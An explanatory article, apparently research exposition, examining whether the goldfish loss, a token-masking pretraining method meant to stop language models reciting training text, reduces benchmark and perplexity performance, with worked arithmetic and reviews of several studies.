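# Does suppressing memorisation during pretraining cost downstream capability?

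## What is memorisation, and how would its suppression show up as a cost?

Memorisation is a large language model's retention of training text in a form it can later reproduce. A model trained on a passage often enough can continue it word for word when a user types the opening lines. Developers have legal and privacy reasons to prevent this. One way is to change pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. The best-tested change is the goldfish loss, which excludes a fixed subset of the text from the training signal. The question is whether a model trained this way performs worse on other tasks.

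### Next-token training and the standard loss

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 1B model has about one billion.

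The quantity that training drives down is the standard loss, or next-token cross-entropy. For a text of $N$ tokens, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, define it as the average negative log-probability of the true tokens:

$$\text{standard loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

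Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the true token $x_t$ after reading all the tokens before it. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Every token carries the same weight, whether it is a comma or the surname in a biography. A good prediction also reduces the loss equally whether it comes from knowing English or from having stored the passage, which is why Hans and colleagues regard next-token training as prone to memorisation.

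Perplexity is the exponential of the same average, normally computed on held-out text, which the model did not train on. Lower perplexity is better. Suppose a model reads three tokens and gives the true ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four tokens, including the true one, would also have a perplexity of 4. A small relative change in perplexity nearly equals the change in loss, so a 5% fall in perplexity, from 20 to 19, is a fall in loss of about 0.05.

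Perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens (Hugging Face, *Perplexity of fixed-length models*). If the three tokens above made up two words, averaging over words instead would give a perplexity of 8 for the same predictions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes this word-level perplexity as comparable across models with different tokenisers. Two perplexities are comparable only if both use the same unit and the same text.

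### Testing for verbatim memorisation

In the usual test for verbatim memorisation, the tester splits a passage from the training data in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix), and lets it continue by always taking the most probable next token. The tester then compares the output with the true continuation. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) calls a passage discoverably memorised when the two match exactly.

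Exact match, the share of passages a model reproduces without error, is the strictest measure of memorisation, but it is somewhat fragile. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, retested sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by Pythia, a family of open models. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32. In the retest, 10 to 20% of the sequences failed, though only a small fraction of the tokens differed. The team suspects small numerical differences between computers.

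Rouge-L gives partial credit by taking the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and dividing its length by the length of the true text. If the true continuation is "the cat sat on the old mat" and the model writes "the cat lay on the mat", the common sequence is "the cat on the mat", which is five words out of seven, or 0.71. Exact match would record a failure. Full recall scores 1. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) puts the score for unrelated passages at about 0.18. This is above zero because any two English texts share some common words in the same order.

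Memorisation rises with repetition and with model size. Xu and colleagues measured both effects by training models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web pages and 2% from old books on Project Gutenberg. They repeated some book passages a controlled number of times, from 1 to 128. Substantial verbatim recall began at about 64 exposures in the 1B model, 32 in the 3B model and 16 in the 8B model. After 8 exposures, Rouge-L on 500-token continuations was still near the floor in both the 1B model (0.183) and the 8B model (0.191). After 128 exposures, it was 0.744 in the 1B model and 0.965 in the 8B model.

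The thresholds are rough, because the exposure counts reported in this range double at each step. They also describe the most favourable case, a prompt from the very start of the training sequence; recall fell sharply when the prompt came from further in. Xu and colleagues extrapolate from only three model sizes to suggest that a 70B model might memorise a passage after two or three exposures. The evidence that memorisation increases with model size and repetition is much stronger. Xiong and colleagues cite many studies in which larger models memorise more, and one experiment in which models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data.

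The same experiment shows why perplexity has to be computed on held-out text to measure ability. The 8B model's perplexity was about 16 on book passages it had trained on once, and 1.01 on passages it had trained on 128 times. At 1.01 the model is nearly certain of every token, which reflects memorisation of the books rather than skill at English.

### Why developers want to suppress it

Hans and colleagues list three risks of memorisation. Customers of an AI company may publish output that contains someone else's copyrighted text, or ship code whose licence forbids commercial use. The company faces an unsettled legal question about whether it may host and distribute a model that can regenerate protected works. A model can also repeat personal information from its training data to strangers. The *New York Times* has already sued OpenAI over copyright.

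Developers can also act before or after pretraining. They can remove duplicates from the data, though near-duplicates, such as the same news story under different headlines, are hard to find in web-scale data. They can filter a finished model's output or try to make it unlearn particular texts, but Xu and colleagues point to studies in which attackers got around such measures. These limits are the case for intervening during pretraining, when the model first retains text. A mistake at that stage would be serious, though, because everything the model can do later builds on it.

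### The benchmarks

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but most people care more about whether it can answer questions. Researchers mostly use multiple-choice tests for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) explain in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, that open-ended writing, mathematics and coding tend to give less useful signals in small models. Seven benchmarks recur in the comparisons of training losses. The question counts below come from Gu and colleagues and cover the full test set or, where it is the usual choice, the validation set.

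| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a described event | 10,042 | 4 | 25% |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 2,376 | 4 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 1,172 | 4 | 25% |
| PIQA | Choose the workable solution to a practical problem | 1,838 | 2 | 50% |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two things a sentence refers to | 1,267 | 2 | 50% |
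| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1,221 | 5 | 20% |
| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 subjects | 14,042 | 4 | 25% |

The chance level is the score that guessing would earn. The figure for ARC is very slightly off because a few questions have three or five options instead of four.

HellaSwag belongs to a line of tests that involve choosing the right continuation of a sentence. After "A woman sits at a piano", for example, the right continuation is that she sets her fingers on the keys. For *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used language models to write wrong endings and kept those that other models had trouble distinguishing from the real ones, though people find them ridiculous. A typical ARC-Easy question is what the Earth's core is mainly made of, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as the options. For the Challenge set, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think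 you have Solved Question Answering?*, kept only questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one that looked up text and one that counted which words occur together.

PIQA tests physical common sense, which *PIQA* (2019) describes as knowledge that people traditionally gain by seeing or experiencing things. In WinoGrande, small changes of wording can change the correct answer. *GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022) gives the example of a trophy that does not fit into a suitcase because one of the two is too large, and the model must decide which. CommonsenseQA questions have one correct answer and four distractors.

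A base model can take these tests without writing anything. Xu and colleagues used software that Biderman and colleagues maintain. It attaches each option to the question separately and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Plain accuracy, which the software labels "acc", is the share of questions answered correctly this way.

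Plain accuracy favours short answers, because each further token makes the total more negative. Suppose a wrong answer is 4 bytes (roughly, characters) long and has a total of −3, while the right answer is 20 bytes long and has a total of −8. Plain scoring picks the wrong answer. Length-normalised accuracy, or "acc_norm", divides each total by the number of bytes, which gives −0.75 for the wrong answer and −0.40 for the right one, so it picks the right answer. However, Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that normalising often over-corrects and favours long answers instead. Xu and colleagues report both versions for HellaSwag and the two ARC sets, and only plain accuracy for the other four. WinoGrande doesn't need normalising, because the software compares the probability of the same sentence ending after each of the two candidates, so the lengths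 are identical.

On MMLU, testers normally print the options with letters and score only the letter, which leaves almost no length to adjust for, as *Evalita-LLM* (2025) notes. But a model has to learn how lettered questions work before its score can reflect its knowledge. Gu and colleagues followed one 7B model through training and found that its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while scoring the full text of the answers already gave a good signal. Biderman and colleagues got 38.0% on ARC-Challenge from GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, when they scored the answer text, and 26.6% with a lettered prompt. If both models in a comparison score 25% on MMLU, their agreement is no evidence that suppression was harmless, because a score at chance has no room to fall.

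### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Scores from different papers are a poor guide to the effect of a training loss, because differences in test setup can change scores by more than suppressing memorisation plausibly would. Gu and colleagues found published ARC-Challenge scores for a single model, Llama-2-13B, between 48.8 and 67.6, depending on how each team had set up the test.

A matched comparison avoids the problem. Researchers train two models with the same architecture, data and settings, change only the loss, and run both through the same tests. Some, including Hans and colleagues, add a control model that never trains on the repeated passages. The control gives the Rouge-L score of a model that cannot have memorised the passages, and it separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the extra text. Matched models' scores still vary a little by chance, so a small difference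 is weak evidence without error bars.

One thing cannot stay fixed. A model trained with the goldfish loss reads every token as context, but some of those tokens do not count in the loss. The ones that do count are its supervised tokens. If one token in $k$ drops out,

$$\text{supervised tokens} = \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\times \text{input tokens}$$

With $k=4$, a model that reads 20 billion tokens learns to predict only 15 billion of them. It has to read 26.7 billion, a third more, to reach 20 billion supervised tokens. If one token in fifty is left out instead, it has to read only about 2% more.

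Researchers therefore have to choose whether to equalise input tokens or supervised tokens. With equal input tokens, both models train on the same text with roughly the same compute, so the comparison measures what a developer would lose by changing only the loss. With equal supervised tokens, the comparison measures whether the remaining training signal is as good per token as the ordinary one. This is a gentler test for the goldfish model, because it trains on more text than the ordinary model. It is also less relevant to a developer who has already used all the good text available and cannot add a third more.

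### What the answer could look like

Suppression might not reduce capability at all. In that case, the two models, when trained on the same number of input tokens, would match in perplexity and on every benchmark where they score clearly above chance.

Suppressing memorisation might instead slow learning. The goldfish model would then trail a standard model trained on the same number of input tokens but match one trained on the same number of supervised tokens. It would need more text and computing to reach the same capability. Hans and colleagues are referring to this when they write that their method is "not a free lunch".

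A less visible cost of suppressing memorisation could be the loss of rare knowledge. Eichin and colleagues note that researchers have proposed memorisation as the mechanism by which language models fit the tails of their training data, meaning the unusual material that appears only a few times. A model that stored less of this material could still do well on tests of school science and everyday common sense. Its average perplexity would hardly change either, because rare facts make up a small share of all tokens. Detecting the loss would require tests of obscure facts.

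Finally, suppressing memorisation might improve a model. Hans and colleagues mention earlier work in which leaving tokens out of the loss improved a model when a second model chose the tokens carefully. The goldfish loss chooses tokens without regard to their content, so that result does not carry over directly, but it does show that training on fewer tokens need not make a model worse. These outcomes can also occur together. A model could match or even beat the model it is compared with on all seven benchmarks and still have lost some obscure facts.

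## How can a training loss block verbatim recall?

A model recites a passage one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. A single wrong token can therefore disrupt the rest of the recitation, because the model is then continuing a text it never saw in training. The goldfish loss exploits this by leaving some tokens out of what the model learns to predict, so that a recitation is likely to go wrong at one of them.

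### One training step

A training step with the goldfish loss begins like any other. In the forward pass, the model reads the whole passage and computes a probability for every token. The difference comes when the software adds up the loss. A mask, which is a list of ones and zeros as long as the passage, determines which tokens count. Where the mask has a one, the token's negative log-probability enters the average. Where it has a zero, the software skips the token, and the step does nothing to make that token more probable in that place. In the notation used above for the standard loss, Hans and colleagues define the goldfish loss as

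$$\text{goldfish loss} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t=1}^{N} G_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $G_t$ is the mask's value for token $t$, and $|G|$ is the number of supervised tokens, those with $G_t = 1$. If every $G_t$ is 1, the formula is the standard loss.

In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the standard loss was 1.39. If the mask removes the third token, the goldfish loss is 1.04, the average of the first two negative logarithms (0.69 and 1.39), even though the model is the same. The training losses of a goldfish model and a standard model are therefore not directly comparable. A fair comparison averages the loss over every token of a held-out text for both models.

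Masked tokens stay in the text as context, so the model still learns what tends to follow them, but it doesn't learn to produce them at those points in that passage. Deleting the tokens before training would teach the model broken sentences.

Hans and colleagues illustrate this with the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, using a mask that drops every fourth token from the loss. In "perfectly normal, thank you very much", the mask covers "thank" and the full stop after "much". They trained one model with the standard loss and another with the goldfish loss for 100 passes over the book, then prompted each with the opening sentence up to "thank". The standard model continued with J. K. Rowling's text. The goldfish model wrote "you", ended the sentence, and then said that the family were not witches or wizards. It departed from the book at "very", which the mask did not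 cover, so recitation can also fail at tokens included in the loss.

### The arithmetic of recall

When a goldfish model reaches a masked token in a passage it has otherwise memorised, it has to predict the token from general patterns of language. Each prediction will often be right, but verbatim recall of a long passage is unlikely because it requires many such predictions to be right in a row.

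Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a toy calculation. Suppose a model trained with the standard loss has memorised a passage so well that it gives every true token a probability of 0.999. If we sample 256 tokens from the model, the chance that all of them are right is $0.999^{256}$, or 77.4%. Now suppose that the mask removed one token in three, and that the model gives the true token a probability of 0.95 whenever it has to guess. For a passage of $n$ tokens, the chance of a perfect copy is

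$$0.999^{\,2n/3}\times 0.95^{\,n/3}$$

With $n=256$, the first factor is 0.843 and the second is 0.0126, so the chance of a perfect copy is 1.06%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the 85 guesses. The goldfish loss does much less to prevent recall of short phrases. For 16 tokens, the chance falls only from 98.4% to 75.3%.

Later work masks far fewer tokens, typically one in fifty ($k=50$). A passage of 256 tokens then contains about five masked tokens instead of 85. If we keep the assumption that each guess succeeds with a probability of 0.95, the chance of a perfect copy is

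$$0.999^{250.9}\times 0.95^{5.1} \approx 0.778\times 0.769 \approx 0.60$$

On this assumption, $k=50$ only reduces the chance of a perfect copy from 77% to 60%. But 0.95 is a very high probability for a guess, equivalent to a perplexity of 1.05 on tokens the model has not memorised. If the probability of a right guess is 0.5, the chance of a perfect copy at $k=50$ is 2.2%. The 8B model that Xu and colleagues trained with the standard loss had a perplexity of about 16 on book passages it had seen once, which corresponds to an average probability of 1/16 per token. At that probability, the chance of a perfect copy is about one in two million.

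The right figure for a heavily repeated passage is probably between 1/16 and 0.95, because the model can use the words it has learned around each gap. The assumed figure matters little at $k=3$, where even excellent guesses fail over 256 tokens. At $k=50$, whether the method works depends on it, so the case for $k=50$ needs experimental support.

The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. First, it treats all masked tokens as equally easy to guess, but in real text the next word is sometimes nearly certain and sometimes an unpredictable surname. One such surname among the masked tokens is enough to stop a recitation. Second, it assumes that the software samples from the model's probabilities. In the usual memorisation test, the model always takes its most probable token, so the recitation continues only if the true token ranks first.

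### Why the mask has to be the same every time

The simplest way to choose the masked tokens is a static mask, which removes every $k$th token from the loss, counting from the start of the training sequence. This works as long as a passage always begins at the same place in the sequence, but on the web it rarely does. Hans and colleagues give the example of a syndicated news article that appears on many sites with different headers, attributions and advertisements. Suppose one site's header is one token longer than another's. With $k=4$, the static mask removes the article's 4th, 8th and 12th tokens in one copy and its 3rd, 7th and 11th in the other. Every token missing from one copy is supervised in the other, so the model can learn the whole article from the two.

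A random mask, which drops each token with probability $1/k$ and is redrawn at every exposure, eventually lets the model learn the whole passage for a similar reason. At $k=4$, the probability that a given token has been dropped every time is 1/4 after one exposure, 1/16 after two and about 1/1,000 after five. In a passage of 256 tokens, the expected number that the model has never been trained to predict is therefore 64 after one exposure and 0.25 after five. From then on, the mask only slows memorisation, since the model still trains on each token in about three of every four exposures. At $k=50$ the slowdown is negligible, since 50 exposures with the mask amount to 49 without it.

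This is also why Hans and colleagues distinguish their method from ordinary regularisation techniques such as dropout, which add randomness to training so that a model fits its data less closely. Noise that changes at every exposure averages out over many exposures. In their training runs, however, the random mask was only slightly worse than the other masks at the same $k$. The gap is smaller than the arithmetic would suggest, and the reason is not clear from the comparison.

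Their main method, a hashed mask, uses the $h$ tokens before each token to decide whether to mask it. A hash function turns those $h$ tokens into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. If the number is below $1/k$, the software masks the token, so it masks about one token in $k$. Whenever the same $h$ tokens recur, in any document and at any position, the decision about the next token is the same.

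The Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly funded research programme, used a version of this for its open language models and published the procedure in *Apertus* (2025). The software first fills a table with random numbers between 0 and 1. It then slides a window along each training sequence, multiplies together the identification numbers of the tokens in the window, and uses the remainder after dividing by the table's size to pick an entry. If that entry is below $1/k$, the software masks the token at the window's end. All of this happens while the data is being prepared, so it takes no time during training. (One sentence in *Apertus* describes the mask as randomly sampled for each batch. The published algorithm does not do that.)

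### Choosing k and h

A low $k$ protects better against memorisation because it puts more gaps in each passage, but it leaves fewer supervised tokens to learn from. As $k$ grows, the goldfish loss approaches the standard loss, and memorisation rises towards its usual level. Hans and colleagues tried values from 3 to 128 and mostly used 4. They also suggest that developers could apply the loss only to documents from high-risk sources, or only late in training, which would limit any drawback to part of the data.

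Choosing $h$ is less straightforward. If $h$ is too small, the mask hides ordinary phrases. Hans and colleagues give the example of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with $h=7$. Counting each word as one token, seven tokens come before "Power". If the hash of those seven tokens falls below $1/k$, the mask removes "Power" every time the full name appears in the training data, and the model may never learn to finish the name. In general, a share $1/k$ of all sequences of $h+1$ tokens goes unlearned. With $k=4$ and $h=7$, that is a quarter of all eight-token sequences, including names and set expressions that a competent model should know.

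A larger $h$ avoids this. The same name appears after many different sentences, so if the hash covers enough of the preceding text, the mask will remove "Power" in some places and leave it in others. Hans and colleagues chose $h=13$. Developers of earlier models had already treated a 13-token overlap between training and test data as a sign of copying, since sequences of that length rarely recur except in copied text. Hans's team considers memorising such sequences undesirable anyway, though some people might disagree in the case of famous quotations or standard legal wording.

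Setting $h$ too large causes two other problems. The hash needs $h$ tokens, so the start of each document can't be masked properly. A single altered token also changes the hash for each of the next $h$ tokens. Suppose two copies of an article differ by one word in every fifty tokens. With $h=13$, the altered words disturb the masking of about a quarter of the text, and the same tokens are masked in both copies everywhere else. With $h=50$, nearly every window contains an altered word, so the two copies have largely unrelated masks and together leak text in the same way as a random mask.

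Xu and colleagues nevertheless chose $k=50$ and $h=50$. They tuned both values in an extreme setting, training only on 10,000 book excerpts of 8,192 tokens, each seen up to 80 times, and then used them in their more realistic experiments. The Swiss AI Initiative adopted the same values for Apertus and credits the calibration to a master's thesis, Xu (2025), in *Quantifying Training Data Retention in Large Language Models*. Simple calculations show that the two settings are very different. The second row assumes that masking decisions are independent.

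| | k = 4, h = 13 | k = 50, h = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens masked | 25% | 2% |
| Chance that 50 consecutive tokens include no masked token | Below one in a million | 36% |
| Following tokens whose masking one altered token can change | 13 | 50 |
| Tokens at the start of a sequence without a proper mask | About 12 | About 49 |

With $k=50$, more than a third of 50-token stretches contain no gap. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words, or one long sentence, so a model trained this way could still recite many individual sentences. The mask should prevent recitation that continues for paragraphs. Xu and colleagues note that most earlier studies of memorisation looked at continuations of only 25 to 50 tokens. A test that short could find a good deal of exact recall in a $k=50$ model even if the loss was working as intended.

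Setting $k=50$ is attractive because it removes so little training signal. If a drop in capability comes mainly from the missing signal, the drop should be much smaller at $k=50$.

### How much recall it prevents

Hans and colleagues began with a test designed to force memorisation. They trained Meta's pretrained Llama-2-7B further on 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each, 100 times over. The model trained with the standard loss could then reproduce 84 of the articles word for word, while the one trained with the goldfish loss at $k=4$ could reproduce none. The goldfish model still retained some memory of the articles, since the sequences its output shared with the true text, allowing for gaps, were about twice as long as those of a model that had never trained on them.

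In a second test, they trained models of about one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of mostly web text, with 2,000 Wikipedia passages each inserted 50 times at random places. At $k=3$ and $k=4$, the distribution of Rouge-L scores on those passages mostly overlapped with that of a control model that had never seen them. This result is stronger than the first because, as in normal pretraining, the repeated text was a small part of a large and varied dataset.

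The team also checked whether recitation fails at masked tokens, as the theory predicts. For each of the 2,000 passages, they recorded the first token where the model departed from the true text. With a hashed mask at $k=4$, all 2,000 recitations failed, 81% of them at a masked token. With a static mask at $k=3$, the share was 94%. Only a quarter of tokens are masked at $k=4$ and a third at $k=3$, so these shares are far higher than chance would produce and are good evidence that the masking causes the failures.

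With a hashed mask, the share of recitation failures that came at a masked token fell to 50% at $k=32$ and 41% at $k=128$. The other failures probably occurred because a model of this size had not memorised the passages perfectly. A larger model with a better memory would make fewer such errors, so preventing recitation would depend more on the masked tokens. The success of a sparse mask in a small model is therefore not enough to show that it would work in a large one.

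Xu and colleagues trained goldfish models with $k=50$ at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used the same book passages and exposure counts as in the memorisation results above, so the standard models are a direct comparison. They gave each model 50 tokens from the start of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. After 128 exposures, the standard 8B model had a Rouge-L above 0.95 on most passages. The goldfish models stayed below 0.4 throughout, even in the conditions that most favour recall. So the pessimistic version of the arithmetic, in which $k=50$ barely changes anything, is wrong for text like this.

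Still, a Rouge-L score of 0.4 is about double the 0.18 that unrelated passages score. On a 500-token continuation, it would mean up to 200 tokens in the right order. Rouge-L allows gaps, so it cannot distinguish scattered common words from several sentences copied exactly, and copying of that length is possible at $k=50$. Measuring the longest unbroken run of matching tokens would distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues also found that recall rose with model size and number of exposures despite the goldfish loss. The increase was small at 8B, but the trend matters for anyone who wants to train a much bigger model.

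The goldfish loss also cannot remove text that a model has already memorised. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on software for training very large models on supercomputers, describes an experiment that continued training existing models with 70 and 405 billion parameters while masking half of all tokens ($k=2$, $h=13$). Exact recall fell to about the level for text left out of the experiment's training, but in the 405B model it rose slightly as training went on. The team suspects that this model had already learned the masked tokens when its original developers trained it on Wikipedia with the standard loss.

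In the Harry Potter example, the model could not recite the passage and made up a fluent alternative. But Xu reports that models often produce repetitive, lower-quality text when they fail to retrieve a passage, whether because of a suppression method or because they saw it too rarely. Since standard models do this too with rarely seen passages, it seems to be a consequence of failed recall in general. The problem affects continuations of particular training passages, so multiple-choice benchmarks would not detect it.

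### What the loss does not prevent

Hans and colleagues say that their method, the goldfish loss, offers no guarantee. It only makes long recitations improbable under normal use. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that mathematically limit the influence of any single example, does offer a guarantee, but it usually reduces performance and increases computing considerably.

The most obvious weakness of a hashed mask is near-duplicates. The mask hides the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage, but an edited copy, another edition of a book or a scan with different errors can change the hashes and expose tokens that are hidden elsewhere. Hans and colleagues recommend normalising the text before hashing, which removes invisible differences such as non-breaking spaces but doesn't help when the words themselves change. The Apertus developers encountered such cases in practice.

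A determined attacker can also try to recover the missing tokens with beam search. This technique keeps many candidate continuations at once, instead of only the most probable one, and looks for one with unusually high overall probability under the model. Hans and colleagues tried this with 30 candidates. The model trained at $k=3$ still resisted, but at larger $k$ beam search recovered increasingly more than ordinary generation did, which makes sense because there are fewer gaps to fill. The attacker needs the beginning of the training passage and control over how the model generates text, which most users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

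Someone who has a text can also still use the model's predictions to tell whether that text was in the training data, which is called a membership inference attack. The simplest version checks how low the model's loss is on the text. A more refined version divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, which corrects for texts that are easy to predict because they are simple or repetitive. Hans and colleagues tested both on 2,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 2,000 others. The figures give the share of training passages that each attack identified when it was allowed to wrongly flag only one in a thousand of the others.

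| Training loss | Found by loss alone | Found by loss and zlib |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, k = 3 | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| Goldfish, k = 4 | 8.5% | 88.5% |
| Goldfish, k = 32 | 92.2% | 99.4% |
| Goldfish, k = 128 | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Standard | 97.6% | 99.8% |

The goldfish loss defeats the crude attack at low $k$, but the sharper attack still finds most of the passages. This is unsurprising, since even at $k=3$ the model trains on two thirds of every passage. The loss would presumably give almost no protection at $k=50$, which lies between two rows of the table. These passages appeared many times in training, so the figures probably overstate how easy it would be to detect a text that appeared once.

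A goldfish model can learn the content of a passage without being able to reproduce its wording. Hans and colleagues compared generated and true continuations using BERTScore, which uses another language model to measure similarity of meaning. The score was 97% for the standard model, 75% for the goldfish model at $k=4$ and 5% for a control model that had not trained on the passages. Exact reproduction was 85% for the standard model and zero for the other two. A goldfish model can therefore leak a paraphrase, which is a serious limitation if the passage contains someone's medical history. The result is encouraging for capability, because the model had evidently learned much of what the passages were about.

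## What did the first comparison, at one billion parameters, find?

Hans and colleagues introduced the goldfish loss in June 2024 and made the first matched comparison of its effect on capability. They trained models of 1.1 billion parameters from scratch, tested them on six benchmarks and tracked their loss on held-out text. Benchmark scores hardly differed between models trained with the goldfish loss and those trained with the standard loss. On held-out text, the goldfish model had a higher loss than a standard model trained on the same amount of text, and about the same loss as a standard model trained on the same number of supervised tokens.

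### The seven models

The team trained seven models with the architecture of TinyLLaMA, an earlier small open model, on 20 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from RedPajama, a public collection of web pages, and was used only once. Five models used the goldfish loss with a hashed mask, at $k=3$, 4, 8, 32 and 128, and one used the standard loss. The training data for these six also included the 2,000 Wikipedia passages from the memorisation test described above, each appearing 50 times. The seventh, a control, used the standard loss on RedPajama alone.

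The Wikipedia passages made up about 204 million tokens, or 1% of the training text, according to the notes released with the models from *Goldfish Loss* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024). That count includes all 50 repetitions and the padding that fills out short passages. The mask applied to all the text, so a goldfish model also lost training signal on billions of tokens of web pages that appeared only once in training and that it was unlikely to memorise. This makes the experiment a reasonable test of how the loss affects ordinary learning.

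All seven models were trained on the same number of input tokens, so their supervised tokens differed, from 13.3 billion at $k=3$ to 19.8 billion at $k=128$. This comparison is less favourable to the goldfish loss than matching supervised tokens would be. Each run took 1,280 GPU-hours, or about ten hours on 128 GPUs. The team released one model for each setting, so the released models can't show how much scores would vary between runs with the same loss.

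### Benchmark scores

Four of the six benchmarks appear in the table above: HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA and WinoGrande. The other two are OpenBookQA, which has four-option questions on elementary science, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short Wikipedia passages. Hans and colleagues found "no systematic differences" in overall performance between the control, the standard model and the goldfish models.

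The scores appear in a bar chart without exact values, on an axis that runs from zero to about 60%. A five-point gap would be obvious at that scale, but a one-point gap would be hard to see. The result therefore rules out a large drop in accuracy on these tests, but not a small one.

The paper does report average scores for a different experiment, in which the team trained Llama-2-7B further on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model averaged 45% before the extra training and 46% after it, with either loss. This is weak evidence about pretraining, because the extra training lasted only 100 steps and Meta had already pretrained the model with the standard loss.

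Another reason for caution is that the 1.1B models were weak, all averaging below 50%. Three of the six tests have two options and three have four, so guessing would average 37.5%. The models therefore scored less than 12.5 points above guessing, and a modest loss of ability would change the average by only a fraction of that.

The comparison across values of $k$ is more informative, because a model misses a third of its training signal at $k=3$ and less than one hundredth at $k=128$. If the missing signal strongly affected these tests, average accuracy should rise visibly with $k$. Hans and colleagues saw only marginal differences, both across values of $k$ and when they replaced the hashed mask with a static or random one.

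They also tried a hash of only four tokens. Such a short hash should keep a model from learning many common phrases, yet average accuracy barely changed. Perhaps the models learned enough from similar phrases to compensate. Multiple-choice tests may also be poor at detecting this kind of damage, since a model only has to rate a phrase above the alternatives without producing it.

The models generally scored similarly, except on BoolQ, where the control model, which had not trained on the Wikipedia passages, did poorly. Adding the passages improved the score as much with the goldfish loss as with the standard loss. This is encouraging because the goldfish loss was meant to stop the model from reciting those same passages, so the benefit of training on them evidently did not depend on being able to recite them.

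It is less clear what the benefit was. Counted once, the 2,000 passages contain about 4 million tokens, which is very little text to produce a large gain in reading comprehension or general knowledge. The models may have adapted to the style of an encyclopaedia. On a yes-or-no test, a weak model's score can also change a lot if it starts giving one answer more often. Equal gains from such a shift would not be evidence that the goldfish models had learned as many facts.

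### Loss on held-out text

Held-out loss is more sensitive than benchmark accuracy because it reflects small changes in the probability of every token in the test text. During training, Hans and colleagues measured it on 12 million tokens of RedPajama for a standard model and for goldfish models with $k=4$ and $h=13$.

When both models had read the same number of input tokens, the goldfish model trailed. The team calls this a "mild slowdown" and doesn't give the size of the gap. They then trained goldfish models on 26.7 billion input tokens, which gave them 20 billion supervised tokens, the same as the standard model. The final losses were nearly identical. (The first version of the paper gave 200 and 267 billion tokens for these runs. The revised version of November 2024 gives one tenth of those figures, which fits the size of the team's other runs.)

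One way to fit in the extra text is to keep the same number of updates but enlarge the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its parameters. In the benchmark runs, a batch held about 2 million tokens. At $k=4$, only 1.5 million of those would count in the loss, so the batch must grow to 2.7 million for 2 million to count. The other way is to keep the batch size the same and make a third more updates, about 12,700 instead of 9,536.

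With the larger batch, the goldfish model's loss followed almost the same curve as the standard model's throughout training. Hans and colleagues recommend this adjustment to anyone switching to the goldfish loss. They suggest that the curves match because both models use the same number of supervised tokens per update and their learning rates, which set the size of each update, fall at the same pace.

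With more updates, the goldfish model was ahead of the standard model for most of training, although it finished at about the same loss. The team suspects the learning rate here too. In the benchmark runs, the rate fell gradually from 0.0004 to 0.00004 over training, and a longer run makes more updates at the high rates. The lead therefore probably came from the training schedule rather than from masking.

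The learning rate can also distort a comparison at equal supervised tokens. In the first version of their paper, Hans and colleagues plotted loss against supervised tokens for a standard run and a goldfish run with the same input. The goldfish curve dipped below the standard one near its end. The goldfish run finished with three quarters of the standard run's total supervised tokens, and its learning rate had reached the minimum. At the same count, the standard run still had a quarter of its training left and a higher learning rate. Loss tends to fall as the learning rate comes down, so the comparison favoured the goldfish model. Only the final losses of two complete runs allow a fair comparison.

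### The quality of generated text

A model could predict text well on average and still write badly, so the team had the models continue documents from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, and scored the results with MAUVE. MAUVE gives a higher score the more closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones in style and variety.

When the models always chose the most probable next token, their scores were only slightly lower than those of the standard and control models at every $k$. When they sampled with some randomness, their scores rose slightly as $k$ increased. Hans and colleagues link this rise to the larger number of supervised tokens at high $k$. Besides held-out loss, this is the only result in which performance seems to depend on how much signal the mask removed, though the trend is small and comes from single runs.

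### The price in text and computing

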